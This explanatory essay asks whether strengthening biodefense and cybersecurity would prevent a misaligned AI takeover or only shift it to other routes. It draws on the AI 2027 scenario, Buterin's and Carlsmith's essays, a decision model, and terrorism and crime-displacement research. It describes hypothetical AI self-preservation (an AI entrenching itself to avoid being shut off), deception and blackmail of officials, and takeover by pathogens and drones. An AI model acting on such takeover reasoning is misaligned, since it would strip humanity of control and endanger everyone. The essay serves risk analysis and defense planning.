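# Would Closing the Bioweapon and Cyber Routes Stop an AI Takeover, or Only Redirect It?

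## What is the substitution objection?

The substitution objection is that if people block one way for an artificial intelligence to seize power, a capable AI would turn to the next easiest. Some researchers and technologists want to make a takeover harder by strengthening biodefense and cybersecurity, since engineered pathogens and hacking look like the easiest ways to carry one out. If the objection is right, air filters and secure software would change how an AI catastrophe unfolds without making it less likely.

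A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control that humans cannot reverse, even if it kills no one and people live comfortably under it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the tension between those two dangers, similarly describes the harm as humanity losing control over its future. A superintelligence is an AI vastly better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

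A route is a chain of steps by which an AI could achieve takeover. The biological route uses engineered pathogens, or the threat of them. The cyber route uses hacking, either as the main means or as the step the rest depends on. Defenders close a route when they make it fail, or make it so difficult that it is no longer the attacker's best choice. Route substitution occurs when the attacker responds by switching to another route.

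### Why pathogens and hacking come up first

Accounts of AI takeover tend to involve the bioweapon route, the cyber route or both, even when the writers doubt that anyone can forecast the details. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls such forecasting futile, like predicting the exact moves of a chess program that is certain to win, but still sketches a rough scenario. The AI plans and gathers resources, gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons.

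The appeal of bioweapons and hacking is partly practical. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can reach people the attacker never has to find. The work also fits in a modest building. In the replies to *Why not constrain wetlabs instead of AI*, a question on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that a credible biology lab needs less infrastructure than training a large AI model and is less conspicuous. Hacking needs even less, because an AI already runs on computers, and other computers hold the money and private messages it could use. Another contributor in the thread quotes a sketch in which an AI breaks into most of the world's connected devices, makes or steals a fortune, bribes and blackmails people into working for it, and has them build robots that then kill them.

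Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, was more skeptical when he and two colleagues asked whether an AI could kill every human being. He described their answer in 2025 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They judged that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of the people it infected would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens, however, could probably kill nearly everyone, with self-isolating communities as the main obstacle. The only other extinction method they found plausible was releasing a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases. That seems harder than using pathogens, because the AI would have to manufacture the gases on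 an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

Many of these accounts also assume that attack is generally easier than defense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists an "offense-dominant" technology base as a critical factor in the case for expecting a superintelligence to cause extinction. Anyone who rejects that assumption will find closing routes more attractive.

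### The "race" ending of AI 2027

The best-known worked example is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee votes six to four to keep using it because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

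Agent-5's next steps are mostly political. It becomes a trusted adviser to officials and executives through lobbying, good advice, and perhaps a little blackmail when it is very sure it won't be caught. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans have a plausible chance of control. By the end of 2028, AI-managed industrial zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems merge into one, Consensus-1, under cover of a peace agreement, and everyone understands that humans would lose a fight. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030 to release a dozen pathogens in major cities. They spread without symptoms to almost everyone, then a chemical spray triggers them and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

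The AI releases the pathogens about two and a half years after humans have probably lost control. It already holds great power by then, and it uses the pathogens to kill people who have become an impediment.

Agent-5 also chooses between routes in the scenario. In late 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but it prefers to entrench itself slowly within existing institutions because the humans could still "pull the plug". According to the substitution objection, an AI would compare routes in this way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not claim to know that events would happen like this. They too use the chess comparison, and they say they are not particularly attached to this version.

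### The proposal to close the routes

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to the scenario in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted on LessWrong with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario assumes, but he sets that aside and disputes the final step. In his reading, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if technology moves that fast, defenders should have some of it too.

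He proposes defending against pathogens with filtered and ultraviolet-treated indoor air, constant passive testing, early detection of unknown viruses, and stronger immune protection. He estimates that together these would stop even measles from spreading. To prevent hacking, he wants developers to check software and hardware for flaws, with AI help, before anyone depends on them. To counter persuasion, he wants a less monolithic information environment and personal AI tools that answer to their owner and warn of manipulation. He considers an AI victory through pathogens, hacking, or persuasion "far from a slam-dunk".

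Buterin argues that biodefense works only if the AI does not already control all local physical security, cannot hack the defenses and switch them off, and has not talked people out of defending themselves. He therefore partly anticipates an attacker who goes around the filters. He also concedes that the filters would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. He aims to make a clean victory for the AI unlikely, without promising one for humans, and hopes that an AI with much to lose would then not attack at all.

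### The objection in numbered steps

The LessWrong question about wetlabs (biology and chemistry laboratories) had already raised the issue in a simpler form. The questioner noticed that most stories of AI catastrophe involve engineered organisms or nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines), and asked why governments should not regulate the laboratories. Governments already regulate chemistry, and a law against ordering arbitrary DNA over the internet would be a far smaller change than a law against running arbitrary software.

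One commenter answered that something much smarter than a human has many ways to take control, so making just one of them harder gives "a false sense of security". Someone replied in the same thread that this was "a fully general argument", since it would count against any single safeguard, and recommended stacking several imperfect layers instead. Jackson Wagner took a position between them, writing that protective equipment and other measures that work against any pathogen might foil cruder plans based on engineered pandemics but would not work against advanced nanotechnology.

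In a comment on Buterin's essay, Abram Demski wrote that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan humans can come up with, so finding fault with each plan in turn misses the point. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the older idea behind this argument, which comes from research on AI goals. If designers add a penalty to rule out the action an AI judges best, the AI may next choose the most similar action that the penalty doesn't cover.

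The parallel is useful but loose. A penalty is part of the AI's own decision rule, so the AI needs only a gap in a definition to get around it. An air filter is a physical defense, and if it works, the AI has to find another way to overpower people, which could be much harder.

Stated in full, the objection runs:

1. The AI wants takeover, and a particular weapon matters to it only as a means.
2. Several routes would each be enough for takeover.
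3. The AI can tell which routes defenders have closed.
4. The AI can afford the next-best route, in the sense that attempting takeover by that route still looks better to it than not attempting takeover at all.
5. Therefore closing a route changes the method and leaves the outcome as it was.

Human history bears most directly on the claim that the attacker cares only about the end, because it can show whether people switch methods when a route closes. People often have a weapon they know, or one they prefer for its own sake. An AI may have no such attachments, so the historical evidence transfers imperfectly, but it may have others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, allows in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that an AI might have inhibitions about some of the steps on the way to power. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to killing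 would not treat all routes as interchangeable.

Whether several routes suffice depends on which ones would remain after biodefense and cybersecurity had improved, and how much harder those are. How well the AI can tell which routes are closed depends partly on how completely such defenses can close them, because a half-closed route is difficult to judge from outside. It also depends on who builds the defenses, since an AI that designed the filters would know their gaps.

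Affordability is where I would expect most of the disagreement to lie, were the claim not so often left unstated.

Carlsmith breaks the AI's decision into parts: how likely the attempt is to succeed, what success would bring, what the AI must do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good its life would be if it never tried (its best cooperative option). Closing the AI's best route makes an attempt less attractive by the gap between that route and the next-best one. The AI will still go ahead by other means unless the gap is large enough to make cooperation the better choice. In the earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith observes that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that can take over very easily and by a very wide variety of methods, and that the AI's incentives become far less clear once either assumption weakens. The substitution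 objection relies on the same two assumptions. Whether closing one route changes what an attacker can achieve therefore depends on the size of the gap, which may differ between attackers.

The conclusion can also be too strong even when the premises are roughly true. An AI that switches routes but loses two years, or runs a greater risk of exposure, is worse off than before. Whether partial closure is worthwhile depends on what people could do with the delay or warning.

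### Three different adversaries

Participants in this debate often have different attackers in mind. The wetlab questioner's proposed law on DNA orders makes good sense against a person or small group who uses an AI system to fill gaps in skill. Such people may want mass death or revenge and have no interest in governing the world. They have limited money and patience, and some of them may have nothing to switch to if the one weapon within their reach stops working. *Misalignment or misuse?* separates this danger from misalignment for a further reason: an AI that faithfully obeys its users removes the threat of rebellion but not the threat from the users.

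A roughly human-level misaligned AI has no overwhelming advantage. Humans might catch it, retrain it or shut it down, so it has to take failure seriously. If its easiest route is closed, the added difficulty of the remaining routes could therefore be decisive. One contributor to the wetlabs thread argued that defenses help when they raise the level of intelligence an AI needs for its easiest route, and raising that level would matter against this kind of AI. The same contributor doubted that laboratory rules would raise it, since a plan that depends on inventing nanotechnology already requires a very intelligent AI.

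The objection is strongest against a superintelligence, which could find routes that nobody has listed. Wagner, though interested in partial measures, agreed that they would be worth little against a truly superintelligent AI. But an AI's ability to take over also depends on what it controls and whether humans can shut it off. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is already far beyond human researchers in its specialty, yet it doesn't attempt a coup because it fears being shut off. Consensus-1 doesn't have that fear because it has factories and drones. Buterin's critics mostly argue about Consensus-1, but a defense that fails against it might have mattered at an earlier stage.

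### Preventing extinction and preventing takeover

A defense can defeat a weapon without keeping humans in control. Vermeer's team at RAND considered only extinction, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million, and preceded the country's surrender. The death toll understates what the conquest took, since a German army was already inside the Netherlands. But the example does show that an attacker can take control with far fewer deaths than extinction would require. An AI in secure control could also bring about extinction later.

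Kokotajlo makes the same distinction in his comments on Buterin. He grants that countermeasures could prevent a single decapitating strike. But he argues that to keep Consensus-1 from winning the war, France would have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies, and a power grid that resists superintelligent hacking would not be enough.

Suppose every building in the race ending had Buterin's filters and lamps, and the pathogens of mid-2030 largely failed. Billions of people who would otherwise have died might live, at least until the drones came. Consensus-1 would still run the factories and the weapons, and every government would still listen to it. Air filters would not have affected the steps that gave it that position, which were the committee's vote in 2027 and the trust that officials placed in Agent-5 over the following months.

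## When does closing one route change what an attacker can achieve?

Closing a route changes what an attacker can achieve if the next-best route is much worse, or so poor that the attacker would rather not attack. A simple model makes both conditions precise.

Suppose a misaligned AI has several routes to takeover and can attempt one of them. Each route offers a chance of success, *p*. Success brings a gain, *G*. Failure brings a result, *F*, which could be negative if humans would delete or retrain an AI they caught. Trying also has a cost, *c*, made up of money, time and anything the AI dislikes doing along the way. To the AI, the route is worth:

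*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *c*

The AI's best cooperative option is worth *B*. The AI compares *B* with its most valuable route. It attempts takeover if the route is worth more, and otherwise it cooperates. Rearranging the comparison gives a break-even chance of success, below which an attempt makes no sense:

(*B* + *c* − *F*) ÷ (*G* − *F*)

The break-even chance rises if cooperation becomes more attractive or the attempt more expensive. It also rises if failure would be worse.

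If defenders close the most valuable route, the AI falls back on the next-best one and loses the difference in value between the two, which is the cost gap. But if the next-best route is worth less than *B*, the AI cooperates instead of attempting a takeover. It then loses less than the cost gap, because cooperating is worth more to it than the next-best route, and the chance of takeover falls to zero. Closing a route can therefore protect humans a great deal even when the AI loses little.

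### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and the example ignores costs, so a route's value equals its percentage chance of success. That chance is 60 percent for the biological route, 55 percent for the cyber route, 40 percent for a war fought with military robots, and 25 percent for a political route, on which the AI gains power through influence and trust.

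| Routes closed | Best route left | Chance of takeover if cooperation is worth 30 | Chance of takeover if cooperation is worth 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Biological (60%) | 60% | 60% |
| Biological | Cyber (55%) | 55% | 55% |
| Cyber | Biological (60%) | 60% | 60% |
| Biological and cyber | Military robots (40%) | 40% | 0% (no attempt) |
| Biological, cyber and military robots | Political (25%) | 0% (no attempt) | 0% (no attempt) |

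Closing only the biological route cuts the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points, because the AI turns to hacking instead. Closing only the cyber route doesn't reduce it, because the AI wasn't going to use that route. If cooperation is worth 30, closing both cuts the chance by 20 points, four times the sum of the separate reductions, so the closures complement each other. A government that judged a biodefense program and a cybersecurity program separately would find benefits of 5 and 0 points, and might reasonably cancel both.

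Closing one route alone does so little because the top two routes offer similar chances of success. Lowering the biological route's chance from 60 percent to 54 would achieve as much as closing it, since the AI would switch to the cyber route either way. Had the cyber route offered 20 percent instead of 55, closing the biological route alone would have cut the chance of takeover by 20 points.

If cooperation is worth 45 to the AI, closing both routes cuts the chance of takeover by 60 percentage points, because the AI would then rather cooperate than fight a robot war with a 40 percent chance of success. The AI's own prospects fall only from 60 to 45. Raising the value of cooperation from 30 to 45 while leaving the routes open would not have reduced the chance of takeover, because the AI would still prefer the biological route.

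On these numbers, the substitution objection is nearly right about closing either route alone. It is also right that an AI with a cooperative option of 30 would switch to robots, although the chance of takeover would still fall by 20 points. It is wrong about the AI with a cooperative option of 45, which has another route but doesn't take it.

### What sets an AI's incentives

The model's quantities correspond closely to the parts of an AI's decision that Carlsmith describes in the second essay of his series. *G*, the value the AI places on success, is what he calls its ambition. Its dislike of the steps along the way, which he calls inhibition, is part of *c*. Its aversion to failure lowers *F*, and its satisfaction with the best alternative to going rogue sets *B*.

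His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she'll have to live abroad under a false identity, so the money is worth less to her than at home. She may also dislike lying and stealing, or fear arrest. Whether she tries depends on all of this and on how much she likes her job. Her employer could secure the payment system, and could also pay her more.

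Closing routes can do more to deter an AI that is averse to failure. Suppose failure is worth −50 to the AI in the worked example and cooperation is worth 30. The break-even chance of success rises from 30 percent to about 53. The biological and cyber routes still exceed that threshold, but the robot war doesn't, so closing the top two routes now prevents the attempt. If the biological route were closed, lowering the cyber route's chance of success from 55 percent to 53 would also be enough.

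An AI's inhibitions can cause the closure of one route to raise the chance of takeover. Suppose again that failure is worth 0 to the AI, but that it dislikes mass killing enough to take 10 points off the value of the biological route alone. That route is now worth 50 to it, so it chooses hacking, which is worth 55. If defenders then close only the cyber route, the AI turns to pathogens, which are far deadlier and raise the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points, to 60 percent. This can happen because the AI chooses the route it values most, so its second choice can be more likely to succeed and kill more people than its first.

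None of these effects would help much against an AI that could take over very easily by many different routes. As Carlsmith explains, such an AI hardly needs to think about failure, because failure is so unlikely, and if it has inhibitions, it can probably find a route that respects them. It only has to prefer ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative. In the model, an AI with ten routes that each offered a 98 percent chance would lose nothing if defenders closed nine of them. Carlsmith considers such dominance disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities rise very fast, but he doesn't think it follows from superintelligence alone, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have been improving defenses and rival projects would have powerful systems of their own.

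In the seventh essay of the series, Carlsmith distinguishes restricting an AI's options for going rogue from rewarding it for cooperation, such as through credible promises of payment or legal rights. In the worked example, each seems to make the other more useful. Closing two routes leaves a 40 percent chance of takeover if cooperation is worth 30, but no chance if the value of cooperation is also raised to 45. Carlsmith is most hopeful about using both with early, weaker systems, because an AI that could easily seize power could also seize whatever humans offered as a reward.

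### Steps that several routes share

The worked example treats the routes as separate, but some steps appear in several of them. A route's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Making a shared step harder therefore lowers the chance of success for every route that contains it.

Suppose all four routes require the AI to run copies of itself on computers that its developer doesn't control. If defenders cut its chance of doing so by a third, each route's chance of success also falls by a third. The biological route falls to 40 percent, the cyber route to about 37, the robot war to about 27 and the political route to about 17. If cooperation is worth 30, the chance of takeover drops by 20 points, the same as if defenders had completely closed the biological and cyber routes. If cooperation is worth 45, the AI makes no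 attempt. Defenders don't need to know which route the AI prefers to get these results.

Hacking may be a step that several routes share. An AI that attacks with a pathogen could still need it to reach laboratory equipment or hide its purchases. If the biological route's chance of success fell from 60 percent to 45 without hacking, closing the cyber route alone would cut the chance of takeover by 15 points instead of 0. The zero in the table holds only if the other routes don't need hacking. Buterin argues that biodefense works only if the AI can't hack the defenses. If so, good cybersecurity also helps keep the biological route closed.

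A step is shared only if every route requires it. In AI 2027, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser while its developer is still willingly running it, so a measure against unauthorized copying would not have blocked that path. If the political route in the example needs no escape, it keeps its 25 percent chance however well the developer guards the AI. That would not matter if cooperation was worth 30, because the AI would prefer to cooperate. If cooperation was worth 20, guarding the AI could not reduce the chance of takeover below 25 percent.

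### When defenders or the AI are unsure

Defenders would not know any of these numbers. They might not even know whether pathogens or hacking offered the better chance. Suppose each is equally likely to be the route with a 60 percent chance of success, and the other has a 55 percent chance. Closing one of them then cuts the chance of takeover by 5 points half the time and by nothing the other half, an average of 2.5 points. Closing both still cuts it by 20 points when cooperation is worth 30, whichever route is better. Uncertainty about the ranking therefore reduces the already small expected benefit of closing one route, but doesn't change the benefit of closing both.

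If defenders are unsure how much the AI's cooperative option is worth to it, closing a route can lower the risk of takeover without crossing a known threshold. Suppose they consider any value from 0 to 100 equally likely. An AI whose best route has a 60 percent chance of success would then have a 60 percent chance of finding an attempt worthwhile, so the overall chance of takeover is 36 percent. Closing the biological route lowers this to about 30 percent, and closing the cyber route as well lowers it to 16 percent, because the added difficulty makes an attempt both less likely to happen and less likely to work.

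The most damaging uncertainty concerns routes that nobody has listed. Carlsmith regards what he calls superhuman strategies as the main obstacle to restricting an AI's options. These are plans that humans could not have thought of, or would not recognize as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. If the example included one such route with a 50 percent chance of success, closing the biological and cyber routes would cut the chance of takeover by only 10 points instead of 60, even with cooperation worth 45. If defenders think the hidden route is as likely to exist as not, the expected benefit with cooperation at that value is 35 points. That is still large, but it depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

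The AI may also misjudge its chances. It decides whether to attempt takeover based on its own estimate, but the real chances determine whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose defenders have closed the top two routes, cooperation is worth 45 to the AI, and it believes a robot war has a 50 percent chance of success when the true figure is 40 percent. It attacks, so the closures have cut the chance of takeover from 60 percent to 40 percent instead of to zero. An overly cautious AI that rated every route 20 points too low would value the biological route at 40 and cooperate even with every route open.

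An AI can also misjudge its chances because defenders have hidden something from it. If they closed the biological route completely and the AI did not find out, it would choose that route and fail, because it would not know that it needed to switch. If it could see the closure, it would switch and have a 55 percent chance of success. Air filters in public buildings would be hard to conceal, but a system for detecting suspicious laboratory orders might not be.

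### Results from research on terrorism

Terrorism researchers have studied a similar problem with more elaborate mathematics. A government with a limited budget has many sites to protect, and a terrorist group chooses where to strike. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, first considered independent sites, where money spent protecting one has no effect on another.

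Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, use two sites to explain the reasoning. The expected loss at each site is the chance the attacker chooses it, times the chance the attack succeeds, times the damage. If the attacker's choice never changed, the government should divide its budget so that the last dollar prevented the same expected loss at both sites. But as one site becomes harder to attack, the attacker turns to the other. A government that expects this concentrates its budget less on the site that at first looked more threatened.

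In Powell's solution, the government divides its budget so that the attacker's best remaining option gains the attacker as little as possible. The rule holds even when the government's losses don't equal the attacker's gains. According to Sandler and Siqueira, the attacker in this model cannot see how the government divided its budget. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, reached the same rule for a government that commits its resources before the attacker decides where to strike.

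To apply the rule to the worked example, suppose that each unit of spending lowers one route's chance of success by one percentage point, and that cooperation is worth 30. Spending 35 units on biodefense lowers the biological route to 25 percent, but the AI can still use the cyber route at 55 percent. Spending 20 units on biodefense and 15 on cybersecurity lowers both routes to 40 percent, the same as the robot war. After that, lowering the AI's best chance by another point takes three units of spending, because defenders have to lower all three routes together.

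Powell also considered border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. These correspond to measures against a shared step. Sandler and Siqueira report that the government should spend on border defense until another dollar there does as much good as another dollar spent on individual sites. In the model, then, general measures deserve funding only if they achieve enough for what they cost.

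*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values most. An earlier summary with the same title (Bier, 2005) lists the main assumptions. The attacker sees the defenses perfectly and makes one attack, on the target where value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. No finite spending makes a target completely safe, and the first dollar spent on a target does the most good. That last assumption would fail for a measure that achieved little until nearly every building had it.

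A defender sometimes does better to leave a target more vulnerable, even if extra protection would be free, because protecting it would redirect the attack to something more valuable. Bier warns that terrorists who find their usual targets protected could adopt methods that are harder for them but more lethal. The AI in the earlier example did this when it turned from hacking to pathogens.

Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 stories use it. If terrorists then attacked 99-story buildings, they would lose little by switching, and society would be hardly any safer. When targets are very numerous and the defender can't tell which the attacker prefers, the best choice in the model is to defend none of them. Bier recommends concentrating on a few especially attractive targets or making attacks in general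 less worthwhile.

The second recommendation depends on what Bier calls the attacker's opportunity cost, the value of what it gives up by attacking. This plays the same role as *B*. An opportunity cost means that protection can deter the attacker as well as redirect it. Without one, the attacker always strikes somewhere, and making every target equally harder to hit doesn't change which one it chooses. Bier and her colleagues found that the best level of protection can first rise and then fall as this cost increases. The effect of protection rises and falls similarly in the worked example. Closing the top two routes cuts the chance of takeover by 20 points if cooperation is worth less than 40, by 60 points if it is worth between 40 and 60, and by nothing if it is worth more than 60, because the AI would not have attacked anyway. Bier compares this last case to countries that spend little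 on defending themselves against their allies.

Bier and colleagues also found that the defender should announce its defenses, which seems to conflict with the advantage of hiding a closed route from an AI. The difference is that in their comparison, an attacker who can't see the defenses still works out where a sensible defender would put them, so secrecy doesn't surprise the attacker. Bier allows for exceptions, such as a decoy computer that a hacker mistakes for a valuable one. Similarly, a government with too few air marshals for every flight does better to hide which flights have them. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines the dilemma of a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak, but whose spending could reveal them.

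### How a takeover differs from an attack on one of many targets

A terrorist who is kept away from a skyscraper may destroy a smaller building instead, killing fewer people. Much of the benefit in Bier's model comes from diverting attacks to targets where the losses are smaller. In an AI takeover, humans would lose control of their future whichever route the AI used. Diverting the AI from pathogens to a political route would therefore prevent the takeover only if the political route was less likely to work or not worth trying.

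This also changes the incentives of whoever pays for defenses. Bier and her colleagues favor central planning partly because separate owners overspend, each trying to divert the attack to someone else. Nobody could escape a takeover by diverting it to a neighbor, so the more likely problem is that each country or company would leave the expense to others, as Bier notes can happen with computer security.

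There may also be far fewer routes to takeover than terrorist targets. There are thousands of tall buildings, many of them nearly interchangeable, but few methods could plausibly overpower all of humanity, and some of those look much harder than others. The advice to defend nothing may therefore not apply to takeover. However, the defender in these models knows each target's chance of being hit successfully and is unsure only of what the attacker values. With a superintelligence, the uncertainty would probably be reversed. Defenders could guess that it wanted control, but they would know far less than it did about which methods would work.

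*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models a conflict that is closer in structure to a takeover. The attacker needs to defeat only one network, while the defender has to save them all. Both sides commit forces without seeing the other's choices, and whoever commits more at a point wins it. In one type of network, the attacker must win at every point, so the defender can save it by holding any single point. A route made of several necessary steps works the same way.

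In their model, more networks help the attacker and more points in each network help the defender. If the two sides have equal stakes and there are four networks of five points each, the formula gives a 20 percent chance that the attacker does not attack at all. Removing one network raises that to 40 percent. Closing one route helps the defender much more here than in the worked example, because the remaining routes are equally hard and the defender can guard them more heavily once there are fewer. But the networks have no points in common, so the model leaves out steps that routes share.

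Their attacker never strikes more than one network, though they note that in earlier models, which used different rules for deciding each fight, it attacked all of them. An AI might also combine routes, or try another after one failed. Suppose the AI in the worked example could try all four routes, its chances on each were independent, and failure never stopped it. Its overall chance of takeover would be about 92 percent. Closing the biological route alone would cut this by 12 percentage points, closing the cyber route alone by 10, and closing both by 37. Closing either one alone would then be clearly worthwhile. However, an AI that humans could still shut down might get only one attempt, and the smaller figures given earlier would apply.

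The worked example also keeps the AI's effort fixed, as many models of terrorism do. Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker decide how hard to try, and Sandler and Siqueira report that stronger defenses can lead the attacker to try harder, up to a point. An AI that found the biological route closed might spend an extra year preparing the cyber route and raise its chance of success above 55 percent. Lost time would then be part of the disadvantage of switching routes.

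All of these attackers switch as soon as another option is worth more to them. Bier's model explicitly leaves out hackers who attack the best-defended systems for the challenge, and it doesn't account for a group that keeps using a familiar weapon out of habit.

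## Do attackers switch when a route is closed?

Human attackers often switch to another method when their usual one becomes harder, but seldom completely. After airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s, hijackings fell while kidnappings and assassinations by terrorists rose. Many burglars and thieves instead commit fewer crimes when a target becomes harder. An attacker's response seems to depend mainly on how fixed their goal is and what else they can do. A misaligned AI may be more like the terrorists in both respects.

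### Metal detectors and embassy walls

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Until then, hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter, as Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. Screening immediately reduced that average by almost 11, and the reduction lasted.

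Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether other kinds of attack had taken the place of hijackings. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. Simply comparing the years before and after 1973 could mislead, because terrorism rises and falls in waves for reasons that have nothing to do with airports. Their method therefore also estimates how each count would have moved anyway. For a single type of attack, a simplified version is:

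hijackings this quarter = *a* + *b* × (hijackings last quarter) + *c* × *D* + chance

*D* is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterward, so *c* measures the change in hijackings in the quarter the detectors arrive. *b* measures the carry-over from one quarter to the next. If *b* were 0.5 and *c* were −5, hijackings would be 5 lower in the first quarter than without the detectors, 7.5 lower in the second and eventually 10 lower, which is *c* ÷ (1 − *b*). The full method, vector autoregression, has an equation like this for every type of attack, and each equation also includes the recent counts of the other types. Researchers can therefore test whether kidnappings rose after the detectors arrived by more than the earlier pattern of attacks would predict.

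Terrorists switched to other kinds of attack after airports installed metal detectors. Sandler reports estimates of 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds, and 7 more assassinations. Together, the increases exceed the fall in hijackings, although the detectors also reduced threats and incidents involving diplomats. In Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, Enders describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other attacks that take complex planning, such as kidnappings.

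Annual totals from the US State Department, which Sandler reproduces, are consistent with that account. International terrorist attacks averaged 377 a year from 1970 to 1972 and 374 a year from 1973 to 1975. Deaths more than doubled between the two periods, from 314 to 698. A few large attacks can dominate a year's deaths, so these totals can't prove anything on their own, but they give no sign that the detectors reduced terrorism overall.

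The United States also fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, studied the effect with a simpler form of the method. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel increased, because attackers could still reach them outside the compounds. These assassinations were deadlier than the attacks the fortifications prevented.

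Some attackers kept the same route and found a way through it. Sandler notes that they replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, because metal detectors could not pick up the substitutes. Threats of punishment accomplished even less than barriers. Two American laws of 1984, whose provisions included life sentences for taking US hostages, had no statistically detectable effect on terrorism against Americans. Barriers discourage attacks by making them likely to fail, which is called deterrence by denial, and they at least changed what terrorists attempted.

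### Doubts about the terrorism findings

In *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism program with even moderate rigor. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs, summarizes their pooled results for airport security. Across five studies, tighter security led to about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The combined change was not statistically significant, which is consistent with near-complete substitution but also with a modest benefit. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably describe many of the same events and shouldn't count as five independent confirmations.

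A more serious difficulty comes from *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), which analyzed 828 hijackings from before 1986 to estimate whether policies lengthened the time between attempts. The policies significantly reduced hijackings by people without a terrorist purpose, but did not significantly reduce terrorist hijackings. Many hijackers in that period wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom. The paper also cites an estimate by the economist William Landes that, without mandatory screening and with the risk of arrest held at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings, mainly of American aircraft, from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

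These results don't fit easily with a simple account in which terrorists gave up hijacking and took up kidnapping. The terrorism data may include some flights forced to Cuba, since those flights crossed a border and their motives can be hard to classify. If so, part of the fall in hijackings came from people who were never likely to become kidnappers or assassins. The rise in other attacks would then need another explanation, such as the growth of groups that had always preferred those attacks. A method that depends on the date of a policy can't easily distinguish that growth from substitution.

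The same results show that closing a route can work well against some attackers. For example, a person who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba would have gained nothing by assassinating a diplomat instead.

### What happens when ordinary crime gets harder

Criminologists call switching "displacement", and they have studied it far more often than terrorism researchers have. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with locks or identity checks, without trying to change the people who commit it. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Crime appeared to move or change form in 26 percent of these checks, and in 27 percent it also fell among places or targets that the measure did not protect.

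This second effect, the diffusion of benefits, can occur because offenders don't know exactly where a new measure applies, or because they decide that the whole activity is no longer worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down 572 of the checks by what might have changed:

| What might have changed | Number of checks | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
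|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

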